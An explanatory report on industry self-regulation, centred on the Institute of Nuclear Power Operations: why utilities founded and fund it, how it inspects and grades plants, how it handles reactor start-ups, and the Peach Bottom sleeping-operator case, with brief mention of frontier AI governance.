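# Industry self-regulation that held up: INPO in nuclear power and other successes

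## What industry self-regulation is, and how to tell whether it held up

In industry self-regulation, a body created or funded by an industry's own firms writes, monitors or enforces the industry's rules. Stockbrokers, advertisers, airlines and nuclear plant operators have tried it. Some of these bodies only issue a code of conduct and a logo, others employ inspectors, and a few can put a member out of business. A private body that both sets and enforces rules for its member firms, sometimes with powers given by law, is called a self-regulatory organisation.

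The "self" in industry self-regulation refers to the industry rather than the individual firm. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), an encyclopedia entry on the law and economics of the subject, describes a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and that produces results firms would not reach by acting separately in the market. A company's safety policy for its own staff, however strict, therefore falls outside the definition if the company answers to nobody else for it.

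Governments have practical reasons to allow such schemes. Firms usually know their technology better than officials do, private rules can change faster than statutes, and the industry pays most of the bill. In some fields the state would struggle to write the rules at all. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of consumer schemes by an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of advertising, where rights of free expression limit what a government can require. Firms often hope to head off a law. Critics reply that an industry will write its own rules for its own benefit. Ogus quotes the view that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset". Capture means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

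Schemes vary most in what happens to a firm that breaks the rules. In the weakest, firms pledge to meet a standard and nobody checks. In stronger schemes, a trade association sends inspectors and can reprimand or expel a member. In the strongest, a private body holds legal powers, and a firm that breaks its rules may lose the right to trade. The OECD found government involvement this strong mainly in financial services, where the state can make membership a condition of an operating licence.

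A self-regulation scheme can be strict without having legal authority. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, sends teams to evaluate every plant. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that INPO nonetheless issues no regulations and has no legal authority over the utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects American reactors, has that authority. INPO is therefore near the middle of the scale, with a government agency regulating the same plants.

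### Why firms break rules they want others to keep

A free rider is a firm that benefits from the industry's good name without following the practices that earn it. *The role of self-regulation*, an article in the environmental trade publication edie, distinguishes free riders that sign up and feign compliance from those that never sign up. A small example with made-up figures can show why an ordinary firm would be tempted to do either.

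Suppose ten firms of equal size sell the same hazardous product. Following the industry's safety rules costs each firm $3 million a year. Each firm that ignores the rules causes accidents and scandals that cost the industry $10 million a year in lost business. Customers cannot tell the ten firms apart, so every firm, including the one that ignored the rules, bears $1 million of that loss.

If all ten firms comply, each pays $3 million, and if all ten cheat, each loses $10 million, so every firm prefers that all comply. But a firm that cheats while the others comply saves $3 million and bears only $1 million of the damage it does, so it comes out $2 million ahead while the other nine lose $9 million between them. A firm gains the same $2 million by cheating no matter how many of the others already cheat.

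| Other firms that cheat | Cost to a firm that complies | Cost to a firm that cheats, without inspection | Cost to a firm that cheats, with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3m | $1m | $4m |
| 4 | $7m | $5m | $8m |
| 9 | $12m | $10m | $13m |

The last column adds inspectors who catch a cheat one year in four and a penalty worth $12 million, so cheating costs a firm an expected $3 million a year in penalties. Cheating now costs more than complying in every row. If the inspectors' wages cost each member half a million dollars, a compliant firm pays $3.5 million in all, still far less than the $10 million it would lose in an industry where firms cheat.

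More generally, cheating pays when *c* > *s* + *pF*, where *c* is the cost the firm saves by cheating, *s* is the part of the resulting damage that falls on the firm itself, *p* is the chance of being caught, and *F* is the penalty for being caught. In the example, *c* − *s* is $2 million, so with a one-in-four chance of detection, any penalty above $8 million deters cheating. If the penalty is the loss of an operating licence worth $100 million, inspectors need to catch only slightly more than one cheat in fifty.

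Expulsion fits the same formula, with *F* equal to the value of membership. That value is high for a firm whose insurer or main customers require membership. If a firm would lose only the use of a logo, expulsion barely hurts it, and it can keep operating outside the association and damaging the industry's reputation. This is roughly what happened in American telemarketing. From 1985 the Direct Marketing Association kept a list of people who did not want sales calls, but according to the OECD, the scheme was voluntary and the association could punish only its own members. The government judged it ineffective and wrote binding rules. Free riding can also weaken a scheme from within, because honest members bear costs that cheats avoid. Lenox (2006), a study of how trade-association schemes survive, notes that firms may leave for this reason until the institution collapses.

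Firms in real industries vary more in size than those in the example. Suppose one firm had 40 per cent of the market and bore 40 per cent of any loss of reputation. Its own lapses would cost it $4 million, more than the $3 million it could save, so it would comply unprompted. It might even pay for inspectors to watch the others. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, trace this argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a group can provide a common good when one or a few members value it enough to carry more than their share of the cost. The example also treats losses from rare disasters as a steady annual cost. An expected loss of $1 million a year may be a loss of $100 million once a century, and a manager who plans to retire in five years can be tempted to ignore it.

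### Four conditions that might make a scheme work

Shared fate is a situation in which one firm's failure imposes large costs on all firms in the industry. Rees put the idea into the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, his history of American nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. Shared fate makes cheating profitable, because the other firms bear most of the cost. If customers could tell the ten firms apart, the full $10 million would fall on the cheat and nobody would need a scheme. But shared fate also gives the other nine firms good reason to police the cheat, since they lose $9 million a year to it. If the common loss is severe enough, for example because one accident would lead the government to close every plant, even the cheat's own share may exceed what it saves. The pattern of American trade-association codes fits this account. Nash surveyed environmental codes and found them in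 industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

Motive is of little use without detection. One way to detect problems is peer inspection, in which experts drawn partly from other firms in the same industry examine a firm. A working reactor operator knows where another operator would hide a problem. Ogus argues that self-regulatory bodies can monitor more cheaply than officials because they understand the trade and its members are more likely to trust them. But peers may go easy on one another because they know their own turn will come, or they may use an inspection to hurt a rival. King and Lenox suggest that assessment and punishment may need to be in the hands of "informed outsiders". Peer inspectors are informed, but whether they are independent enough to count as outsiders depends on who employs them and who reads their reports.

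The penalty is the hardest part for competitors to supply themselves. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits how far firms may punish one another, and a trade association depends on its members' fees. Regulator backing puts government power behind a private body through a credible threat of legislation, delegated authority, or compulsory membership. It can raise the penalty well beyond embarrassment, and compulsory membership also stops firms from staying out. Ogus cites studies of advertising and of commodity exchanges in which self-regulators became aggressive only when they saw a threat of public intervention. He cautions that an industry may not believe the threat, because stepping in is costly for the state. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes have also used pressure from campaign groups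 to discipline members. A gatekeeper, which is a firm that controls access to the market, such as a dominant retailer, may also enforce the industry's rules by refusing products or companies that break them.

A small number of members should help for two reasons. First, if an industry had three equal firms instead of ten, each would bear a third of the $10 million loss, or $3.3 million, and cheating would be unprofitable even without inspectors. This holds only if the total damage stays the same as the industry shrinks. If one lapse costs every firm a fixed amount, the number of firms doesn't change the incentive to cheat. The second reason, which is more robust, is that a few firms can agree on rules more easily and spot cheating sooner, as the OECD observes. The OECD also warns that a few firms can collude more easily, and Ogus describes how "quality" rules can keep newcomers out and prices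 up.

These conditions are hypotheses, and two of them come partly from studying INPO. King and Lenox, contrasting INPO with a weaker programme in the chemical industry, pointed to INPO's smaller membership and to the NRC standing behind it. Finding both conditions at INPO therefore proves little. The conditions are useful only if other successes have them and failures tend to lack them. King and Lenox also mentioned a rival explanation, that regulation had reduced economic competition among the nuclear utilities. A firm under less pressure on price can better afford to comply.

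Scholars also disagree about whether formal penalties are necessary. King and Lenox describe, and then test, one school's argument that shame before other chief executives, new professional norms and the exchange of good practice can change conduct on their own. The formula can accommodate this view, since embarrassment that an executive wants to avoid adds to *F*, and a safer practice that also saves money lowers *c*. How large these effects are is an empirical question.

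### Three tests, and the trouble with studying successes

A scheme has held up if it has lasted at least a decade, has shown results that someone outside the industry measured, and has been strong enough to enforce its rules against an important member. A decade is arbitrary, but it is long enough for the scandal that prompted the scheme to fade and for the founding executives to move on.

Duration proves little on its own, because a body can last for the wrong reasons. Professional licensing is the standard example. Ogus reports strong evidence that lawyers, dentists and eyeglass suppliers earned more under licensing than competition would have allowed, even after researchers controlled for factors such as the cost of training. Members therefore had good reason to keep the licensing bodies going, whether or not the public benefited.

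Someone outside the industry should measure whether self-regulation worked, so that the industry isn't judging itself. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012. According to the OECD, a government department surveyed borrowers the following year and found that the lenders did not fully comply, which a count of signatories would not have shown. Outsiders should also measure results, such as accidents or sales to children, because a firm can write every procedure a code requires and change nothing else.

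The hardest test to pass is enforcing the rules against an important member. Expelling a small firm with few friends is easy, but a large one may pay much of the body's budget and supply members of its board. If the large firm knows it is safe from enforcement, its *F* is close to zero, and smaller members will notice.

Even a scheme that passes all three tests may not have caused the good results. New technology or tougher law might have brought them anyway. There may also be a selection effect, where members do better because better firms joined rather than because the programme improved them. If members have half the accident rate of non-members, we need to know their rate before they joined. Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is, if worse firms are the ones that join. King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join the chemical industry's Responsible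 Care programme.

A similar distortion affects the choice of cases, because successes can show how a scheme might work but not how often similar schemes fail. The OECD found that most of the schemes in 23 case studies had provisions for monitoring, enforcement, sanctions and resolving disputes, and took these to be the basic elements of success. But the review acknowledges that the 23 leave out schemes that did not work, and most had not been independently evaluated. If failed schemes had the same provisions on paper, the provisions do not explain why the others succeeded. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) run a related risk in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws eight lessons for AI companies from aviation and nuclear power, two industries where they consider industry consortia key to better safety.

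Failures are useful to study because they can show which conditions are not enough to make self-regulation work, which a study confined to successes would be slow to discover. In the early 1990s American companies sold information and entertainment over the telephone, and tens of thousands of people found charges on their bills for services they had thought were free. Two trade associations, both opposed to government regulation, drew up a plan to require firms to disclose all charges and to ban misleading advertising. Some telephone carriers added their own safeguards. The OECD records that these efforts did too little to stop the deception, and Congress passed a law in 1992. The associations presumably knew that a law was possible. If so, the threat of legislation was not enough by itself.

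INPO is the fullest case of apparent success. Reactor operators worldwide and the offshore oil industry have copied it. Airlines undergo safety audits and share accident data. In the United States, industry bodies rate films and video games, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees stockbrokers under federal law. Responsible Care and other disappointing programs serve as comparisons for all of these. It is not yet clear whether self-regulation will hold up among frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

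## Why American nuclear utilities created INPO, and who stays outside it

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. The emergency cooling system started, but the operators misread what was happening and cut it back. This severely damaged the core. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, and other investigators concluded that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

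The Commission did not think operator error explained much by itself. The operators' training had prepared them for normal running, and the written procedures could be read as telling them to do what they did. The industry had also been warned. Operators in an earlier accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, and a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, saw that the same mistake could be disastrous in other circumstances. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, he wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

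The Commission also found that people in the industry equated meeting the regulations with being safe. It wanted a stricter government regulator, but said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". It asked for standards covering management, quality assurance and operating procedures, with independent evaluations of each plant. It asked the industry to collect and analyse operating experience from every plant and pass the lessons on quickly, which might have got the engineer's warning to the operators who needed it. The Commission had studied one utility closely, so it said its advice applied only to the extent that this utility was typical.

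The Commission named the "recently created" Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a possible vehicle for the programme, so the utilities had acted before the Commission reported on 30 October. According to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a set of slides by a former Constellation Energy executive, industry leaders founded INPO in less than six months. INPO's own account, the last part of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), credits the Commission with influencing the decision. The Commission could have done so before it reported, since the utilities knew that a presidential inquiry was under way and could guess that it would call for changes.

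According to Wallace, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives left it with more authority. It now has 22 members, including every organisation licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and INPO reports that none has ever left. Chief executives of member companies make up nearly all of its board, and an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry reviews its work.

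Members' dues supply most of INPO's budget of about $110 million a year, which comes to roughly $1.2 million for each of the 95 large American reactors. The board sets each member's dues based on its number of sites and reactors. Membership costs more than the dues because members also lend staff. These loans bring INPO's workforce to about 375, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

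### What one accident costs the other owners

According to INPO's account, the industry continues to support it because utilities share a fate. Wallace notes that after Three Mile Island, companies cancelled 100 new plants and the country issued no new licence for 32 years. Slowing growth in electricity demand and rising construction costs, which both began before the accident in 1979, also contributed. But the accident frightened the public, and even a utility with a spotless record had to build and operate its plants amid that fear.

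The owners also share the cost of an accident directly, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for injuries and property damage from nuclear accidents. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident uses that up, the owner of every large reactor in the country must pay a "retrospective premium" towards the rest.

The figures in the NRC report give the following maximum for a single accident:

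| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Retrospective premium per reactor | $158.0 million |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent | $7.9 million |
| Total per reactor | $165.9 million |
| Total from 95 reactors | $15.76 billion |
| Private insurance at the site of the accident | $0.5 billion |
| Available for one accident | $16.26 billion |

Constellation Energy owns the largest American fleet. *Commitments and Contingencies*, the note on its liabilities in its annual report for 2025, puts its share of the second layer at about $3.5 billion. That is what the owner of 21 reactors would owe, and it is more than a fifth of the pool. Constellation would not have to pay it all at once, because its payments for any one accident are capped at $520 million a year, or roughly $25 million per reactor. It would be paying for almost seven years. (The NRC report gives a much lower annual limit of $7.9 million per reactor,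 but this appears to be the surcharge under the wrong label.)

If the accident happened at a utility with one reactor, that utility would owe the pool $166 million, the same as for an accident a thousand miles away. Constellation would owe 21 times as much for a mistake it had no part in. The utility at fault would also lose its reactor, so it would still have a reason to prevent accidents, but other companies would pay most of the compensation. The ten firms in the earlier example were in the same position. Constellation therefore has good reason to pay for inspectors to visit other companies' plants, which fits Olson's argument about large members.

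Fear of losing public consent, and of what Washington might do next, seems a likelier motive for founding INPO than these premiums. The premiums were much smaller in 1979, and owners owe them only after an accident that does enormous damage outside the plant. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island. Even after inflation, a repeat would probably not exhaust the first layer of insurance, so the other owners would pay nothing into the pool. The premiums help more to explain why the founders' successors have kept paying for INPO.

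### The insurer that reads INPO's reports

Price-Anderson covers harm to the public. The NRC separately requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance, so that the owner can afford to stabilise and decontaminate a wrecked reactor. Constellation buys this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer whose members are the companies it insures.

Through NEIL, each utility's insurance costs depend partly on other members' losses. When losses are low, NEIL can return money to its members. Constellation's share was $44 million for 2024 and an estimated $114 million for 2025. After heavy losses, NEIL can charge extra premiums, which could reach about $297 million a year for Constellation. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, NEIL has never done so.

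Insurance can make the insured less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Those efforts can include monitoring customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover them. NEIL can draw on INPO for the monitoring. INPO members that belong to NEIL have instructed INPO to give the insurer its evaluation reports, which NEIL reviews for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant. INPO's grades also affect what members pay.

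It is less clear whether NEIL formally requires a plant's owner to belong to INPO. If it does, membership is close to compulsory, because the NRC requires the insurance and utilities usually buy it from NEIL. Without such a rule, the pressure to belong would be weaker but still considerable, because a utility that left would have no new INPO evaluations and would have to persuade NEIL in some other way that its plants were safe.

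### Why the utilities could cooperate

Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia could tell one in Ohio how to maintain a pump, or admit an embarrassing mistake, without losing customers or giving a rival an advantage. State commissions set electricity prices to cover a utility's approved costs, so customers paid for much of the spending on safety. In the earlier formula, this lowered *c*, the amount a company could save by cheating. The NRC still relies on this arrangement. It does not review the finances of utilities applying for an operating licence if they recover their costs through regulated rates, reasoning that ratepayers provide the money to run the plant safely.

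Utilities could not count on recovering every cost through rates. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island warned that companies might hold back on new safety measures if state commissions were slow to allow the expense or refused it. It asked the state commissions to consider safety explicitly when they set rates.

Some utilities now compete to sell power but remain members of INPO. They still exchange operating experience through it but keep power-market data to themselves, and INPO expects them not to use its information to gain a competitive advantage. So a body of this kind can survive the arrival of competition. It is less clear whether competitors would have founded one, since these companies had been sharing information for years before they had much reason to hide it.

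Rees puts more weight on community than on insurance or rates. He calls INPO's method "communitarian regulation", meaning that the industry developed its own morality and peer pressure made companies live up to it. In his account, chief executives who knew they were hostages of each other felt entitled to ask how a colleague ran his plant, and the colleague felt obliged to answer. The founding utilities shared a reputation and an insurance pool and had little rivalry, so it is hard to say how much community mattered compared with money. Newcomers to the industry lack some of these conditions, so they offer something closer to a test of how much each one matters.

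### The reactor start-ups of 2026

Eight reactors were under construction across North America in May 2026 and another 90 were in development, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). Many of the companies behind such projects have never built a reactor. INPO had anticipated these newcomers, and in 2023 it made recruiting new operators and technology suppliers part of its ten-year strategy.

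*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an E&E News article, looked at nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new reactors. By spring 2026, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, perhaps within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

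The one-in-nine figure overstates the resistance. The supplier programme is separate from the full membership that licensed operators hold, and some of these companies were years from generating electricity. The pilot companies are also a small part of the field. INPO had 11 reactor vendors in the programme, including Westinghouse and TerraPower, had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more, and was in early talks with another five. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, said these made up most of the front-runners, but acknowledged that INPO had not yet spoken to some of the vendors in the pilot.

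Aalo told E&E News that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. It also questioned how well a model built around large plants would fit small ones. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said that start-ups need to make money, have not seen what INPO does for reliability, and tend to regard it as more red tape.

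Whether INPO would suit small reactors is a serious question. By a rough calculation, its average cost of $1.2 million per reactor adds about 15 cents to each megawatt-hour from a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time. The same charge would add about $15 to each megawatt-hour from a 10-megawatt reactor, the size Aalo plans to sell. INPO would presumably have to charge small reactors much less and inspect them more cheaply.

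Owners of small reactors may also be less exposed to accidents at other companies' plants. Only reactors of at least 100 megawatts have to pay into the Price-Anderson pool. Aalo intends to sell its reactors in 50-megawatt groups, so their owners would not be billed for an accident at a large plant. A young company also has less to lose. An accident could destroy it, but it could not pay out more than its assets and insurance, while older companies would suffer from the damage to nuclear power's reputation. A start-up that stayed outside INPO would then be the kind of free rider that never joins.

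INPO replies by appealing to that common reputation. Place told Camacho that the whole industry is at risk if it does not come together, and the article cites the Fukushima accident of 2011, which stalled a hoped-for nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power. Place also argued that INPO saves its members money, since recovering from even a simple scram, an emergency shutdown of a reactor, costs about $10 million. At that price, INPO would cover its budget by preventing one scram per reactor every eight or nine years. The $10 million figure comes from INPO, however, and describes large plants. INPO has invited the newcomers onto an advisory committee where they can influence how it works with them, and some want its help training operators. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, which may also push the newcomers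 toward INPO.

The start-ups are going ahead before the matter is settled. By 4 July 2026, four companies had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in a test reactor, according to KUNC's *Four nuclear reactors meet Trump’s ‘critical’ July 4 deadline* (2026). Three of them, Antares, Valar and Aalo, were outside INPO's supplier programme in April. Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* reports that Aalo said it had set up its own safety programmes and would have a reactor powering a data centre in 2027. In August the Department of Energy chose 13 more projects for a related programme, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *NRIC selects new Nuclear Energy Launch Pad participants to boost nuclear energy* (2026).

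These test reactors operate under the Department of Energy's programmes, but selling power commercially will generally require an NRC licence. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) reports that a rule the NRC completed on 22 October lets applicants support their applications with data from federal demonstration reactors. Every company that has held a licence for a commercial plant since 1979 has belonged to INPO, but the law does not require new licence holders to join. They may also enter the business as the NRC cuts back its own routine inspections.

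## How INPO inspects, grades and disciplines a plant

INPO inspects each American nuclear plant about once every two years, less often than in 1991, when GAO put the interval at about 17 months. The fullest public descriptions of the process are INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and the chapter INPO wrote in January 2025 for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

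### From the first data to the exit meeting

Before the evaluation team arrives, INPO staff study the plant's performance data, and evaluators watch the plant during a refuelling outage or another time when its staff are busier than usual.

A full inspection team has 18 to 25 people, some from INPO and others practising specialists on loan from other utilities. In 2007, a team also included senior reactor operators, employees of the company under inspection and an industry executive as an adviser. INPO does not say how long the main visit lasts, but its narrower technical reviews take a week of preparation and a week at the plant.

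The evaluators cover operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, training, radiation protection, fire protection, emergency preparedness and industrial safety. They also look at matters that no single department controls, such as equipment reliability and whether managers learn from mistakes. In every evaluation, they watch a crew respond to an emergency in the plant's training simulator, to check for the weakness in handling emergencies that Three Mile Island exposed. They also watch the plant start up or shut down if the timing allows.

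INPO evaluates plants against "performance objectives", broad descriptions of how a well-run plant works, which it writes with help from the industry. Each objective has more detailed criteria, but a plant can excel in an area without meeting every one, according to the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019), which includes a chapter by INPO. While NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with regulations, INPO evaluators judge how close it comes to the industry's best practice, drawing partly on personal experience.

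After the visit, the utility's chief executive hears the findings and an overall grade at an exit meeting. The team often adds comments, which it does not put in writing, about problems that have not yet harmed the plant's performance. INPO describes these comments as subjective and often intuitive. The utility also receives a confidential report on its strengths and weaknesses. In the procedure INPO described in 2007 and 2019, the utility replied with specific commitments, which went into the final report, and the next team checked whether the changes had worked.

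### Lighter visits for good plants

INPO has changed this system considerably since 2007, mostly to spend less time at plants that perform well.

| | 2007 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 15–20 people | 18–25 people | 18–25 people |
| Smallest team, for a strong plant | No reduced team | 6 people, 3 of them industry peers | 4 people, 1 of them an industry peer |
| Review with international peers | About every 6 years | About every 4 years | About every 4 years |
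| Evaluation of the company's head office | Every 4–6 years | Every 6 years | Every 6 years |
| Renewal of training accreditation | Every 4 years | Every 6 years | Every 6 years |

The reviews with international peers follow the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), INPO's global counterpart. They replace an INPO evaluation and still use a full team. Halfway between two of these reviews, INPO makes its own visit, for which it has reduced the team. In 2018 it began to match the team's size to the plant's record. The smallest team then had three industry peers, one of them from the plant itself. By 2025 it had only one, whom INPO calls a "host peer". If the host peer also comes from the plant, a strong plant could go four years without an inspection by practitioners from other companies.

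Since 2014 INPO staff have continuously monitored data from every plant, with each monitoring leader following about six plants. Twice a quarter, INPO sends managers at American plants a summary of its current view of their performance. It puts each plant in one of three categories, called Monitoring, Augmented Monitoring and Full Monitoring, and gives more attention to plants that pose a higher risk to the industry.

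This change has a reasonable argument behind it, since a team of 20 might find little at an excellent plant and the same experts could do more good at a weak one. Monitoring can also catch a decline that begins a month after the inspectors leave. But while the data will show that a pump keeps failing, they may not show that a crew has grown careless until something goes wrong. INPO reviewed its first four smaller evaluations and concluded that they met their objectives, but it was assessing its own reform.

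### What a grade means and who learns of it

INPO grades plants from 1 (which it calls excellent or exemplary) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin to nuclear safety). In practice, it has often used only four grades. As of its 2007 account, INPO had not given a 5 in more than a decade.

Plants graded 1 or 2 tend to have strong leaders, staff who criticise their own work, and reliable equipment. At plants graded 3 or 4, leaders may not set high standards, equipment problems may be widespread, and workers may lack basic knowledge in several areas. INPO has raised its standards over the years, so a plant that doesn't improve is likely to get a lower grade, and a 2 in 2007 required better performance than a 2 in 1990.

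The grades date from 1983. At that year's workshop for chief executives, INPO supplied indicators of how far each plant took part in its programmes, along with an assessment of the plant's overall performance. INPO's board then approved making an assessment after every evaluation and sharing it privately with the chief executive at the exit meeting. INPO later expressed this assessment as a number.

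Rees reports that once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in one room and showed them each utility's latest grade by name. An executive with a poor grade then had to sit among people whose companies his plant could ruin. This pressure costs INPO almost nothing. It also makes it harder for a chief executive to dismiss a poor grade as one team's opinion and tell nobody, as he could if the grade were private.

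Such a session would be an exception to INPO's rule. In its 2025 chapter for the NRC report, INPO lists plant-specific evaluation results among the information members should not share. But it also says its evaluations prompt "peer-to-peer accountability", which would be difficult if peers knew nothing about the results.

The grades also affect what utilities pay NEIL, their mutual insurer for damage to plants, but INPO does not say by how much. GAO found in 1991 that the insurers who cover harm to the public did not receive INPO's reports, so the grades could then affect only part of a utility's insurance bill.

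It is hard to say how much a higher premium changes a utility's behaviour. A utility may bear none of the increase if its state commission lets it recover insurance costs from customers, but one that sells power in a competitive market has to absorb it.

### Event reports, training and help

Evaluations are only one of INPO's programmes. In another, it collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes from all plants and circulates the lessons.

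Plants must send INPO a first report of the most urgent events within six working days, and have 30 or 90 days to report less urgent ones. INPO screens these reports and issues its own at four levels. Level 1 and Level 2 reports contain recommendations that every member must act on, and evaluators later check whether each plant has done so. Level 3 and Level 4 reports describe events and trends but contain no recommendations.

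American plants were submitting more than 2,000 entries a year by 2007, or 30 to 40 per plant. In one case, a plant found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which could have stopped the generator from working when needed. Other plants read the report and inspected their own generators before they failed. In another case, evaluators checking a plant's response to an earlier INPO report found a transformer that would probably have failed catastrophically. These examples come from INPO, which naturally picks good ones, but they show how learning about one plant's problem can help another avoid the same failure.

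INPO also looks for trends that no single plant could see. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO traced the equipment failures behind the rise to four systems, including those that supply water to a plant's boilers and connect its generator to the grid. The remedies involved head offices and suppliers as well as the plants.

Training has a separate system of discipline. INPO's staff and industry peers examine each plant's training programmes, but an independent National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. Each of the board's panels has five members, and no more than two can come from utilities. The others come from universities, training in other industries, and a pool of NRC nominees. INPO convenes and supports the board, so the board isn't wholly separate from INPO. Still, this is close to the arrangement King and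 Lenox suggested, in which informed outsiders decide on punishment.

In 2006 the board considered 160 training programmes at 27 plants. It renewed accreditation for 148 and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation for six months. Both plants spent heavily on improvements and regained full accreditation. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way to meet its training rules, which gives utilities a further reason to keep it.

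INPO also helps plants fix the problems it finds, giving priority to weaker plants. In 2006 it made 289 assistance visits and brought along 327 specialists from other plants. If a plant has trouble with a maintenance task, INPO tries to send someone whose plant does that task especially well.

INPO both inspects plants and helps them, which creates a risk that an adviser who helped design a plant's recovery plan will be reluctant to report that it failed. INPO says it distinguishes clearly between the two roles. But the help also makes inspections easier to accept, because a manager who admits a problem to INPO may get an expert to solve it rather than the fine the NRC might impose.

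### From a private talk to suspension

Most utilities act on INPO's findings without further pressure. INPO's board has approved a procedure for increasing the pressure on members that ignore INPO, refuse to fix a serious safety problem, perform badly for a long time, or have their training accreditation withdrawn or put on probation.

INPO's chief executive first talks to the utility's chief executive. If that fails, INPO can take the matter to the utility's board of directors. It has also had utilities appear before its own board of fellow chief executives. A plant in persistent trouble may meanwhile enter a "special focus" category. In the 2007 version, a board of INPO and industry executives regularly reviews the plant's recovery.

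The last step is to suspend the utility's membership. INPO reported in 2007 that it had never needed to do this, and that suspension would limit a utility's ability to buy the insurance it needs.

Suspension would also hurt INPO's other members. The utility would lose access to event reports, specialist help and inspections when its plant most needed them, and if the plant kept operating, an accident would damage the whole industry. A chief executive might therefore doubt that INPO would carry out the threat. An appeal to the utility's board avoids this problem because it raises the pressure on management while INPO continues to watch the plant. The best documented case concerns Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors run by the Philadelphia Electric Company.

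### Peach Bottom before the shutdown

On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board and set out three years of warnings. The company's president, John Austin, forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC with his own letter (Austin, 1988). Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had foreseen the trouble, but he cited reports and letters by date, and Austin did not dispute the history. Austin wrote that Pate's letter raised no new substantive issues and that management accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response.

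INPO first found clear evidence of decline in December 1984. At the exit meeting, the team told the chief executive and the chief operating officer that it was worried about supervision, accountability and the plant's culture. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". Management was so defensive at the exit meeting in January 1986 that INPO sent another letter about it.

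That March, operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Pate went to Philadelphia in April to see the two executives privately. He was concerned about the event and about the company's failure to teach its operators about similar events at other plants. INPO's system for sharing lessons depends on each utility teaching them to its own staff.

The company responded to the criticism by drawing up an improvement programme in 1985 and a broader one in 1986. It also put the manager of Limerick, its better-run plant, in charge of operations at both plants. INPO returned in October 1986, again ahead of schedule, and raised the grade to 4, but it still attributed many events to poor guidance and supervision of the operators.

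In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations that arose from repeated errors by licensed operators, and criticised the complacency of the operations staff. The agency's senior official wrote to the chief executive that month, and its chairman met him privately in November. INPO and the NRC both pressed the company for most of 1986, but neither got the change it wanted.

### Operators asleep on shift

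In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators at a Philadelphia Electric Company plant had been sleeping on duty. NRC investigators confirmed the reports, according to Stello (1988), *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. Operators had also read material unrelated to work, played video games and at times left the control room area unattended. On 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors.

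The company's internal investigation produced worse allegations. By May the company had reported allegations that essentially every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the months before the shutdown. At least one witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO seems not to have known that operators were sleeping on duty. Its team had been at the plant five months before the shutdown order and had just raised the plant's grade. Pate's chronology mentions sleeping operators only from the time of the shutdown. A scheduled visit is a poor way to catch this kind of misconduct, because operators have every reason to stay awake when they know inspectors are in the building. INPO had, however, correctly identified the weak supervision that allowed it.

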